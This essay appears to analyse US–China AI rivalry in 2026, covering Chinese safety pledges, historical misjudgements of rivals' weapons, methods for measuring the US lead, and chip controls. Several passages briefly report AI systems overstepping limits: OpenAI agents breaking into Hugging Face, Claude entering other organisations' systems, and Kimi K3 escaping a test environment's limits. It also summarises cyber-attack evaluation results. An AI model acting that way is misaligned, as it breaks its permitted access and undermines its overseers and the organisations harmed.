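About two weeks before the essay appeared, China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, made a more practical promise. Wang Ruomeng, an official there, said China would speed up work on a comprehensive AI law and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as Zhou Yifei (2026) reported in *How to Respond to the Risk of AI Replacing Jobs?* The agency also wants companies to disclose risks promptly and report incidents and vulnerabilities.

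Wang also promised businesses some relief, including transition periods, lower compliance costs and "regulatory sandboxes", which let companies test products under supervision with more tolerance for error. A colleague at the same press conference promised "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in core technologies. The agency wants AI to grow both quickly and safely, and has not said which it would put first if the two conflicted.

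Much depends on what the standards contain. China still had no unified national AI law when Caixin's *China to Accelerate Basic and Comprehensive AI Legislation* (2026) appeared the next day. Authorities had started building a safety benchmark for AI models in July, but *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes its concerns as data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). Life-cycle standards of that kind would make chatbots more reliable but do little about loss of control. If regulators instead required developers to test whether a model evades oversight, and could hold back a model that failed, the November promise would have been serious.

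### What are the statements for?

Chinese officials have several audiences when they talk about AI safety. An essay in *Qiushi* tells Party members which subjects they can safely discuss. Officials tell foreign governments, especially in poorer countries, that China offers fairer rules than the United States, and they tell Washington that its export controls stand in the way of cooperation. According to Sina Finance's *AI Safety Challenges Need All Countries to Face Them Together* (2026), Wang said at the November press conference that no single country could handle AI safety alone and that a Chinese model had helped to deal with a recent international incident. He was presumably referring to Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which the AI platform Hugging Face used to analyse a break-in by OpenAI's agents in July.

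State media also combine the themes of public service and national achievement. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) presents the standards as "global public goods" and quotes no critic. Phoenix's *China Fits AI with a "Safety Valve"* (2026) reports the planned safety rules, then reports that Chinese open models had overtaken American ones in share of worldwide downloads, by 17.1% to 15.8%.

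Some Chinese analysts see American warnings about AI as partly self-interested. CGAIG's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), from a research centre at Fudan University, notes that Anthropic proposed a conditional global pause in June, three days after filing for a share listing. It treats the company's safety message as partly a way to impress investors and hold back competitors. The Inquirer's *AI's greatest risk*, which also appears on the website of Tsinghua CISS, a security institute in Beijing, describes risk assessment as "strategic gamesmanship" in which the United States, Europe and China each stress the dangers that suit them.

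A self-serving statement can still be sincere. It is weaker evidence, though, because the speaker would have had reasons to make it anyway. A small calculation shows how much weaker. Suppose an analyst begins by thinking there is a 50% chance that Beijing takes loss of control seriously. A government that did would publish something like the *Qiushi* essay 80% of the time, and a government that didn't would do so 60% of the time, for its other benefits. After reading the essay, the analyst should put the chance at:

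(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 57%

Suppose that regulators held back a leading Chinese model for three months because it had failed a test of human control. If a worried government would do this 30% of the time and an unworried one 5% of the time, an analyst who had thought the two equally likely should now put the chance that the government is worried at 86%. These numbers are invented, but they show why an action that sets back a country's own companies should change an analyst's estimate much more than one that sacrifices nothing. China has accepted delays for the sake of AI regulation before, when it made companies such as Baidu wait for clearance in 2023. Those rules were largely about what chatbots might say to the public, so they are evidence that Beijing will slow its companies down for something it cares about, but not that it cares this much about loss of control.

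### What developers publish about safety

Leading American developers publish more about safety than Chinese ones. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all issued policies that name dangerous capabilities and describe the safeguards they intend to apply to models that acquire those capabilities. Few Chinese developers publish even their safety test results, as Anthropic has complained. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, graded companies on their safety practices. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−, while Zhipu and DeepSeek both failed. No company did well, and the grading favoured those that publish policies voluntarily, which is more common in America.

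American companies have also disclosed embarrassing failures. Phoenix recounts that OpenAI reported that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and that Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 evaluations and found three cases in which Claude had got into other organisations' systems. By contrast, an outside body, Britain's AI Security Institute, caught Kimi K3 getting round the limits of a test environment in August.

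American models are not necessarily safer than Chinese ones. The worst incidents on record involve American systems, partly because those systems are more capable and partly because American companies look for incidents and report them. China may have had similar incidents that outsiders haven't heard about. Chinese companies also have to satisfy regulators, and outsiders rarely see what they submit. Publishing doesn't guarantee safety either. DeepSeek described R1's safety training in detail, and the model still did badly in American tests.

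Anthropic has called for independent monitors inside AI companies. The Straits Times reports that China has proposed nothing similar, although its standards let developers commission outside safety assessments and envisage outside researchers testing open models. Open weights make such testing much easier, but they also let anyone remove a model's safeguards.

The gap in publication itself matters to a leading power deciding how much to trust its rival. Even if DeepSeek and Moonshot take precautions without publishing them, American officials can't give them credit for work that officials can't see.

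### How well have leaders read rivals before?

Governments have both overestimated and underestimated rivals' weapons programmes, with serious consequences. The first example is the fear of a German atomic bomb, which was reasonable when it began. Two chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and on 2 August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that the process might lead to extremely powerful bombs. He pointed out that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over.

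In 1942 the German army concluded that it could not get a nuclear weapon in time to affect the war, and the work shrank to a modest research effort. That same year the United States began the Manhattan Project, which cost about $2 billion and employed some 125,000 people at its peak. The two countries had reached different conclusions about the usefulness of the same physics. The Americans learned of the German failure in late November 1944, when the physicist Samuel Goudsmit, scientific head of the Alsos intelligence mission, examined captured papers in Strasbourg. Germany had no bomb and not even a working reactor, as Goudsmit recounted in *Alsos* (1947).

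The American project continued after the discovery that there would be no German bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had joined out of fear of one, left when he learned this. In a 1985 memoir in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, he wrote that some colleagues had stayed to see whether the bomb would work, and others because they thought it would save American lives in the war against Japan. The United States tested the weapon on 16 July 1945, more than two months after Germany surrendered. Fear of a rival can start a programme that other motives then sustain, so correcting the original mistake may come too late to matter.

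The Soviet Union encouraged Americans to overestimate its missile force during the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. It launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, and American intelligence agencies soon warned that it could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. Its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted in November 1959 that a single factory had turned out 250 rockets in a year. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his successful 1960 presidential campaign.

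Declassified National Intelligence Estimates show how quickly better evidence lowered US estimates of the Soviet missile force. In June 1961 the director of central intelligence still put it at 50 to 100 launchers. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles, thought there were more, while the Navy thought there were far fewer. By 21 September, after analysts had studied photographs from the new Corona satellites, the estimate was down to between 10 and 25. Historians now usually put the number of operational launchers at about four. The United States was well ahead throughout, and it kept expanding its missile force after learning this.

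The opposite error lasted longer. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972 and was one of its three official custodians. Within about two years it had set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that hid a large weapons programme behind work on vaccines and medicines. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), describe an enterprise with tens of thousands of staff.

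One warning came in April 1979, when an outbreak of anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, while American agencies suspected a military laboratory. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had earlier found the meat story plausible, eventually investigated on site. In *Science* in 1994, he and colleagues showed that most victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. Western governments grasped the true scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted its existence in 1992.

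The convention had no inspectors, and a plant looks much the same from above whether it makes vaccines or weapons. Each side also expected the other to think as it did. American experts had judged biological weapons to be of little military use, and the United States had given up its own in 1969, so some found it hard to believe that Moscow would risk breaking the convention for such weapons. Some Soviet officials apparently assumed that the Americans were cheating too.

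Americans debating AI often assume that Beijing sees the technology as they do. Those who believe that superintelligence will decide everything tend to assume that Beijing secretly agrees, and those who consider it hype tend to believe China when it talks about using AI in factories. The historical cases don't show which group is right. They also don't show how often such estimates go wrong, because people remember the spectacular failures. They do show that a rival's words were a poor guide, since Soviet leaders both overstated and understated what they had. Khrushchev exaggerated his strength, and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that helped it hide a weapons programme.

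### AI as an intelligence target

Frontier AI, like missiles, requires large, visible facilities. According to Chan, American data centres are reaching a gigawatt, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor, and contain hundreds of thousands of chips. China could not easily hide a site of that size, and trade records and chip production figures provide further evidence. It is harder to tell what the chips are doing. A data centre training a dangerous model may look very like one answering customers' questions, just as Biopreparat looked like a drug company. CGAIG adds that improvements in algorithms are difficult to detect from outside.

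AI is in one respect much easier to study than any of the historical programmes, because Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, along with technical reports on how they made them. Foreign laboratories can test these models within days. Americans had no such access to Soviet missiles in 1959. This openness makes another missile gap less likely, at least for models that companies release. It does not protect against an error like the one over Biopreparat, in which a government signs or publishes one thing and secretly builds another.

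The number of developers makes surprises more likely too. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) points out that dozens of Chinese companies can build competitive models, while competition at the American frontier is largely among three. DeepSeek began as a side project at a hedge fund. In June 2026 Meituan, a food-delivery company, released a strong model that it had trained entirely on Chinese chips. Analysts who watched only the famous laboratories would have missed both. But competition among so many companies is also poor evidence of a single national plan to reach superintelligence, because a government with such a plan would probably want to concentrate its scarce chips.

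The largest difference is time. The missile gap persisted for about four years and the Soviet deception for about fifteen, but the American lead in AI is a matter of months, so even a correct estimate of Chinese aims may soon be useless. *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026) summarises a recommendation by the research organisation RAND that the United States invest in better tools for understanding frontier AI abroad, including the compute behind it. That seems worth doing even for a government that already feels sure of China's aims, since it could start a race over a false alarm or lose one by missing a real programme.

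Some of the most useful signs may be easy to watch for. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission. He wrote to Stalin that this probably meant they were working on a bomb, and he was right. If several leading Chinese developers stopped releasing their best models at about the same time, their researchers stopped appearing at conferences, and chips started going to a single project, American officials would have good reason to think that China's aims had changed. If only one company stopped giving its model away, that would be much weaker evidence, because it might just have decided to start charging for it.

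## How far ahead is the United States, and how is the lead measured?

Most independent tests in 2026 have put the best American models about four to eight months ahead of the best Chinese ones, but published figures range from almost nothing to nine months. Two well-known measures moved in opposite directions during the year. The figures conflict partly because they measure different things and partly because a single new model can suddenly change the result.

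### Months and points

Lead time is how long the follower takes to reach a capability level after the leader first reached it. A performance gap is the difference between two models' scores on the same test at the same date. Anyone who wants to turn a gap into a lead time has to know how fast scores are rising:

lead time in months = gap in points / points gained per month

The American lead on an index can grow in points while shrinking in months, because the length of the lag depends on how fast models improve. If the best Chinese model is seven points behind the best American one and both gain one point a month, China is seven months behind. If the gap later reaches ten points and both are gaining two points a month, China is five months behind.

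*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), distinguishes two ways to measure the lead. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader's models were as good as the follower's are now. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to match the leader's current best. The two gaps are equal when the pace of progress is steady but differ when it changes.

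Suppose the leader is seven points ahead and both countries double their speed today, from one point a month to two. The backward-looking gap is still seven months, because the leader passed the follower's present level seven months ago. The forward-looking gap, the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level, is only three and a half months. The backward-looking gap will take another three and a half months to shrink to that length. Most published estimates look backward because analysts can calculate that gap from existing scores, while the forward-looking gap is a forecast.

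### Estimates in months

The research group Epoch AI has traced the lead back to 2023 with its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score. The index uses item response theory, a statistical method psychologists developed for exams. This method estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks.

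Epoch measures the American lead each day by taking the best Chinese score so far and counting how long ago the best American model last scored no higher. It treats scores within one point as equal. From 2023 to about the end of 2025, the lead averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14 months. The longest gap ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

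In Epoch AI's scores from December 2025, the best Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, had 145.3 points and the best American one, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, had 154.0. OpenAI's o3 had passed Qwen3-Max's level in April, so China was about eight months behind. Epoch estimates that the frontier has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate the gap of 8.7 points equals a similar seven and a half months. But Epoch's margin of error for Qwen3-Max ran from 139.8 to 153.2. The low end is roughly the level of DeepSeek's R1 from January 2025, and the high end is slightly above the central estimate for GPT-5.2, which was then a few days old, so an average over three years is much more trustworthy than a figure for one model.

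Epoch AI's newer comparison is between open-weight and closed models, which is close to comparing China with the United States because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open. Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026, the best open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, and by eight points. At a rate of progress of 14 points a year, eight points would be almost seven months. One likely reason for the mismatch is that American companies had recently made large jumps. A jump by the leader immediately widens the gap in points, but the gap in months depends on when the leader passed the follower's present level, which the jump does not change.

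The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), found in May that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind. (CAISI's parent agency, NIST, now calls it CAISSI.) It used a simple form of item response theory in which a model's chance of completing a task depends only on the difference between the model's ability and the task's difficulty:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

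CAISI tested V4 on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, giving each field equal weight. It scored ability on a scale where every 200 points roughly triples the odds of success. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5's odds were therefore about 14 times as high, which means it would succeed about 93% of the time on a task where V4 had an even chance. The American model closest to V4 in ability was GPT-5, which was eight months older.

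DeepSeek's own results were more favourable, and CAISI read them as putting V4 level with American models that were only two months old. But according to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), DeepSeek conceded a lag of about three to six months in its technical paper.

Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June, performed like GPT-5.2 from the previous December, an overall lag of six months. In cybersecurity the lag was only about four months, since GLM-5.2 performed like Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February.

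Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reached similar figures for cybersecurity. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that the institute found GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro four to seven months behind closed models, compared with six to ten months for open models through most of 2025. In UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks but did less well on simulated attacks with many steps. The two governments' separate tests agree fairly closely, though they share much of their method and both governments are on the American side of the contest.

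### Percentages and rankings

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index called the performance gap "effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7% ahead in March. Bloomberg Intelligence, a research service, put the gap at about 15% early in the year, 9% in May and 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. Both sets of figures appear in China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

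A small percentage difference in scores can correspond to a long lag. On Epoch's index, Qwen3-Max scored 8.7 points, or 5.7%, below Gemini 3 Pro, a gap equivalent to eight months of progress. The percentage also depends on the scale's zero, which is arbitrary. If Epoch had subtracted 100 from every score, the deficit would have been 16% and the lag would still have been eight months. Chatbot Arena's ratings also have an arbitrary zero, so a percentage difference on either scale means little by itself.

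By 8 December, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held all of the top ten places on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. China's best model, MiniMax-M4, was twelfth with 47 points, 18 behind Claude Fable 5.2. The gap had been only four points in January.

Some of that change comes from a new version of the index, which gives more weight to non-public questions and to complex agent tasks, in which a model works through many steps using software tools. But Huxiu also reports that the gap grew from 12 points to 18 in little more than a month, as the best American score rose by seven and the best Chinese score by one. New American models are a better explanation for that increase.

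An 18-point gap is about three months of progress at the recent American rate, but more than a year and a half at the recent Chinese rate. One month is too short to establish either rate. A proper estimate would require finding when an American model first scored 47 on the current version of the index.

Chinese experts also disagree about whether the gap is narrowing. Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua University, told China Daily that it had shrunk from two or three years to two or three months. Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, said it "may be widening", according to Egypt Independent. Tang's comment deserves some extra weight because a founder has little to gain from telling customers that American models are pulling away, although saying so might help when asking for chips or money.

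Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026), published in November, gave the highest recent figure, a forecast that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind as American restrictions took effect. There are some early signs of delay. Sources told Reuters that Z.ai had missed its November target for GLM-5.5, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it lost all access to computing power abroad.

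The backward-looking lag grows by a month for every month the follower releases nothing better, then drops when it releases a better model. Slower releases would therefore lengthen the lag even if each new model were as good as ever. An analyst who measures on launch day will also find a shorter lag than one who averages over the year.

### Kimi K3 on different rulers

Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows how much the measured lead can depend on the choice of test. The day after its launch in July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). It also ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 for text while costing 40% less.

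| Comparison | Result for Kimi K3 |
|---|---|
| Moonshot's own 35 benchmarks | Ahead of Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12 |
| Artificial Analysis index, nearest American models | 1.2 to 1.6 months behind |
| Artificial Analysis index, trend lines | 2.9 months behind |
| Epoch's index, nearest American models | 4.4 to 5.3 months behind |
| Epoch's index, trend lines | 6.1 months behind |
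| Forecast for Chinese models to match Claude Mythos Preview | 11 months after its April release |

Moonshot's list of benchmarks favoured what K3 does well. Twenty-four of the 35 tested vision or agent tasks, none tested cybersecurity, biology or the handling of very long documents, and few involved serious mathematics. When Epoch tested K3 on its FrontierMath problems, the model did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

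K3 was strong at coding, however, and matched Fable 5 at writing the kernels that run models on chips. A country could therefore be months behind on average but level with its rival in one of the skills that help it catch up.

scaling01 prefers Epoch's index to the Artificial Analysis one, which in July gave 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems. The blogger considers the latter a guide to everyday usefulness and the former a guide to general ability. That seems right, with two reservations. Epoch had not yet published a score for K3, so the blogger calculated 155.5 from early results, with a margin of error from 153.9 to 158.2. And a single number for general ability describes a lopsided model badly. K3 was lopsided.

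The largest shortfall appeared in cybersecurity. UK AISI and CAISI asked models to turn 41 known vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The top American models were able to run arbitrary code in 20 of the 41 cases on average, while K3 never was. In a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2.

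K3 took over the whole simulated network in one of its ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best American models. If attempts are independent and K3's true success rate is 10%, an attacker who tries ten times has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result would overstate the danger to a well-run company. It is more relevant to a small firm with nobody watching its network.

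The security company Irregular also looked at when models first succeed at long attacks. Every publicly evaluated model scored zero on its tests of these attacks at the end of 2025, and closed American models first solved some in early 2026. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 has now solved some too, perhaps half a year after the American models. K3 could therefore be far below the best American models and still do things that no publicly evaluated model could do at the end of 2025.

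### Where the numbers go wrong

Developers can tune a model to a benchmark, either deliberately or by training on text that happens to contain the answers. Evaluators usually address this by using private tests. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of software problems, DeepSeek V4 scored 74% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in other languages, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%, according to CAISI.

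This pattern fits the suspicion that Chinese developers tune their models to public tests, but does not prove it. V4 also scored only 32% on CAISI's hacking challenges, which are public, compared with 71% for GPT-5.5, so a test's difficulty may matter as much as its secrecy. Readers must also take private tests on trust, because outsiders cannot check the questions. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which administers the export controls that a large American lead would help to justify. But CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly.

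Old tests no longer distinguish between strong models once they all score near the maximum. V4 and GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on one set of competition mathematics problems. On another, GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% and Mythos Preview 95.0%, a difference within the margin of error. Near the top of a test, a large difference in ability produces only a small difference in score. Tripling a model's odds of success raises its score from 44% to 70%, but from 97% only to 99%. An average that includes many nearly solved tests will therefore understate the gap between models.

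Test settings also affect the scores. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10% lower without a special prompt from Z.ai. CAISI also turned off some safeguards on American models when it measured their abilities, so its results show what those models can do, which may be more than ordinary customers get.

Capability scores usually leave out cost and speed. In May, V4 was cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, but by December that advantage had disappeared for at least some models. According to Huxiu, GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index at an average of $1.01 a task, while Z.ai's GLM-5.4 scored 42 at $5.08. scaling01 argues that ignoring such differences understates the American lead, since the side with better chips and more efficient models can run more copies, faster. This matters a great deal for AI research or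 hacking, where thousands of copies can work at once, but less for a single design problem that one good answer would solve.

### Models that nobody outside can test

Almost all of these comparisons use models' release dates, but a company may have a model for months before releasing it. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, and selected partners got the model on 7 April. Fable 5, which scaling01 estimates is about as capable on Epoch's scale, reached the public only in June. If the February version was as good as the later one, counting from public release would date that level of capability about three and a half months late.

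The same blogger suspected in July that American companies were holding back stronger models because of legal uncertainty over releasing systems with dangerous cyber and weapons-related abilities. If so, K3 had caught up with the American models available to the public, but not with the best ones companies had built. The large American gains in the autumn make this more plausible, although companies may have trained some of those models after July.

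Chinese developers could have unreleased models too. They have usually released models quickly, and scaling01 guesses that longer safety testing in the United States adds perhaps another month to the hidden lead. But if a Chinese company stopped releasing models, it would appear to fall behind in outside tests whether or not it really had. The American government can learn about unreleased American models from the companies that make them but knows far less about unreleased Chinese ones, so an estimate based on everything it knows will tend to exaggerate the lead.

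The right date depends on the question. A Chinese hospital or an American software company is affected by the models it can buy or download, while a general worried about a surprise attack should care about the best model the other side has running anywhere.

### What is a month worth?

A seven-month lead now represents more progress than it used to. Epoch AI found that the frontier it tracks began to advance about 90% faster in April 2024. Models that do not reason step by step have improved by six points a year, and at that pace a seven-month lead would be three and a half points. Reasoning models have improved by 14 points a year, which makes the same lead about eight points.

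Automated AI research could speed up progress much further, and its effect on the lead depends on when each country speeds up. Suppose each country gains one point a month and the leader is seven months ahead. Once a country's models reach a certain level, they take over much of the research and progress triples. The leader reaches that level today, and the follower reaches it in seven months. By then the leader has gained 21 points. Its lead time is still seven months, but the performance gap has grown from seven points to 21.

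Now suppose that both countries speed up today, perhaps because the follower can use the leader's models in its own research. The performance gap stays at seven points, but the lead time shrinks towards roughly ten weeks. An official who watched only points would miss this change. An official who watched only months would miss the change in the first case, where the lead triples in points but stays the same in months.

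The evidence does not yet show which case is closer to reality. Huxiu reports that the share of Anthropic's research and development led by Claude rose from under 1% to 26%, and that OpenAI's researchers now run AI agents for the equivalent of 5.7 working days each day, up from half a day. These figures and the rapid American gains of late 2026 seem to fit the first case. But Moonshot was already using an early version of K3 to optimise kernels, so Chinese companies are automating research as well.

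Faster AI progress also makes it harder to prepare during a lead of a given length. Legislators don't draft laws any faster when models improve faster, and a water company may still need half a year to replace an insecure control system. A seven-month lead still gives them seven months, but the models they must prepare for will change more in that time.

### Choosing a measure

A government considering a pause needs the forward-looking gap, which is the time until its rival would draw level. In July 2026, K3 was about five months behind on Epoch's index, but scaling01's trend lines projected that Chinese models would reach Mythos Preview's level in March 2027, nearly eight months later. Its margin of error ran from late December to mid-June. The forecast assumed that Chinese progress would continue on trend, although a pause would leave Chinese companies with fewer new American models to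 learn from. A cautious government would plan for the early end of the range and keep checking.

People who defend computer networks should watch how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones on cyber tasks. UK AISI put this lag at four to seven months, which is roughly how long defenders have between the first closed model with a new hacking ability and an open one that anybody can run. They should look at a model's occasional successes as well as its average performance. They can infer little from the lag about China's military, which may have other systems.

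For a company buying a model, the score and the cost per task matter far more than the lag in months. Percentage gaps help somewhat, since a customer may reasonably ignore a 3% difference. But they are nearly useless for deciding how long a country can safely wait, unless it also knows how fast the scores are rising.

The most recent careful estimates of the lead in months date from the spring and summer, so any single number for December 2026 is a judgement. "Several months" is still the safest description of the US lead in released models, though the autumn rankings and the delays at Z.ai suggest that it has grown since July. That estimate is too uncertain to support a plan that works only if the lead is exactly eight months.

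## What makes the lead grow or shrink?

China has about a seventh as much AI compute as the United States. At the current growth rate of the world's chip supply, that puts China roughly two years behind in compute, yet its best models trail by months. Chinese developers make up most of the difference by getting more out of each chip, using smuggled and rented chips, and learning from American models and research. American policy can block some of these methods far more easily than others.

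### Chip controls since 2022

In his Senate testimony for Anthropic, Chhabra called advanced chips and the tools to make them the most significant "controllable factor" in whether China catches up. Washington can do little about China's engineers or power stations, but it has more control over chips. American companies design the best AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. The first Trump administration pressed the Netherlands to keep those machines out of China.

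In October 2022 the Biden administration barred sales to China of any AI chip as capable as Nvidia's A100, which dated from 2020. Nvidia designed weaker chips for the Chinese market, and the government tightened the rules in October 2023. In December 2024 it extended them to high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory that sit beside a chip's processor.

US policy then changed direction several times. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Trump administration never enforced. In April 2025 the Trump administration required licences for the H20, Nvidia's main chip for China. It relented in July, but China then restricted imports of the chip. In December Trump approved sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department replaced its presumption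 of refusal for such chips with case-by-case review. Large sales do not seem to have followed. In May, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said the company had "largely conceded" the Chinese market to Huawei, according to Forkast.

The latest change to US chip export rules came on 16 November 2026 and took effect on the 19th, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a company to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that it knows will supply Chinese companies with a significant amount of computing power. Buyers in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil also need licences, unless their parent company is American, because officials think too many chips leak from those countries to China.

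The rule was overdue. The administration had promised a replacement for the Diffusion Rule in early 2025, and while it delayed, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies used, according to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026) reported that Beijing accused Washington of using national security as a pretext and promised to take any necessary countermeasures. Trump often threatens or imposes technology restrictions before meeting Chinese leaders, so he may be willing to trade away parts of this rule.

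### How much compute does each country have?

Anthropic's claim that Huawei will produce 4% as much processing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027, comes from McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* (Council on Foreign Relations, December 2025). McGuire assumed that Huawei would make 2 million AI chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, double his central estimates, to show that it would fall further behind even in a generous case. Under his central estimates, Huawei would produce less than 3% as much processing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 1% in 2027.

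Huawei has since made many more chips than in McGuire's central forecast, but its output is still about the share of Nvidia's that he predicted, because Nvidia's chips have got much better. He considered 800,000 chips an aggressive assumption for 2025, twice the highest public estimate. By September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei had made that many in 2025 and would make 1.5 million in 2026. To add up chips of different strengths, analysts use H100-equivalents, each equal to the processing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022. On that scale, Epoch puts Huawei's 2026 output at 880,000 and Nvidia's at 23 million. Huawei's output is therefore just under 4% of Nvidia's, and would be only 6% at the extremes of Epoch's margin of error.

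Huawei is short of good factories and memory. Its manufacturing partner, SMIC, can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. Huawei's best chip of 2025 used Korean memory and processors from TSMC, and Epoch expects Huawei to use up its stock of foreign parts in 2026. With only Chinese memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

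China's disadvantage in these comparisons is greater for training than for everyday use. Answering customers' questions often depends more on how quickly a chip can read its memory than on raw processing speed. Epoch finds that one version of Huawei's newest chip may offer as much memory speed per dollar as Nvidia's. But Huawei can make only about 320,000 of that version in 2026.

A comparison of Huawei with Nvidia also leaves out every chip that China buys, smuggles or rents, and every chip that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including China's own chips. The seven-to-one ratio comes from these figures. Separately, Epoch AI estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025,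 a share that had been falling.

Chips in China add up to about 2 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the total at 2.7 million, including Western cloud services that Chinese companies rent. A colleague of the ChinaTalk analyst got 2.8 million by guessing how many chips Chinese companies would need for the work they do. The two had not compared numbers beforehand, but they admit they could both be wrong.

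### Smuggled and rented chips

Smuggled chips may make up a third of China's compute. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the number smuggled through 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch used two methods. It first added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing on their way to legitimate buyers, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and scaled that up to account for undetected cases, which gave a median of 530,000. It then multiplied the number of dealers in China by what each seemed to sell, which gave 700,000.

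These methods roughly agree, which is mildly reassuring, but each includes a large guess. Epoch assumes that investigators have detected about a quarter of the missing chips, with a possible range of 10% to 80%. Trade records provide some independent support. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

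Some of the smuggling matters for reasons other than frontier AI. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips in about six months. Nobody could train a leading model on 56 chips, but most of the buyers had links to the government and the defence industry.

Export controls hinder China even when some chips are smuggled in. Smuggled chips may sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, and a company that buys a few hundred at a time from dealers will struggle to assemble the tens of thousands of matching chips that a large training run needs.

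Renting compute was easier because it was mostly legal until November. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 were commercially available to rent. Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much went to Chinese customers. Moonshot warned that its releases could slow to one a year without foreign compute, which suggests that it was renting a great deal.

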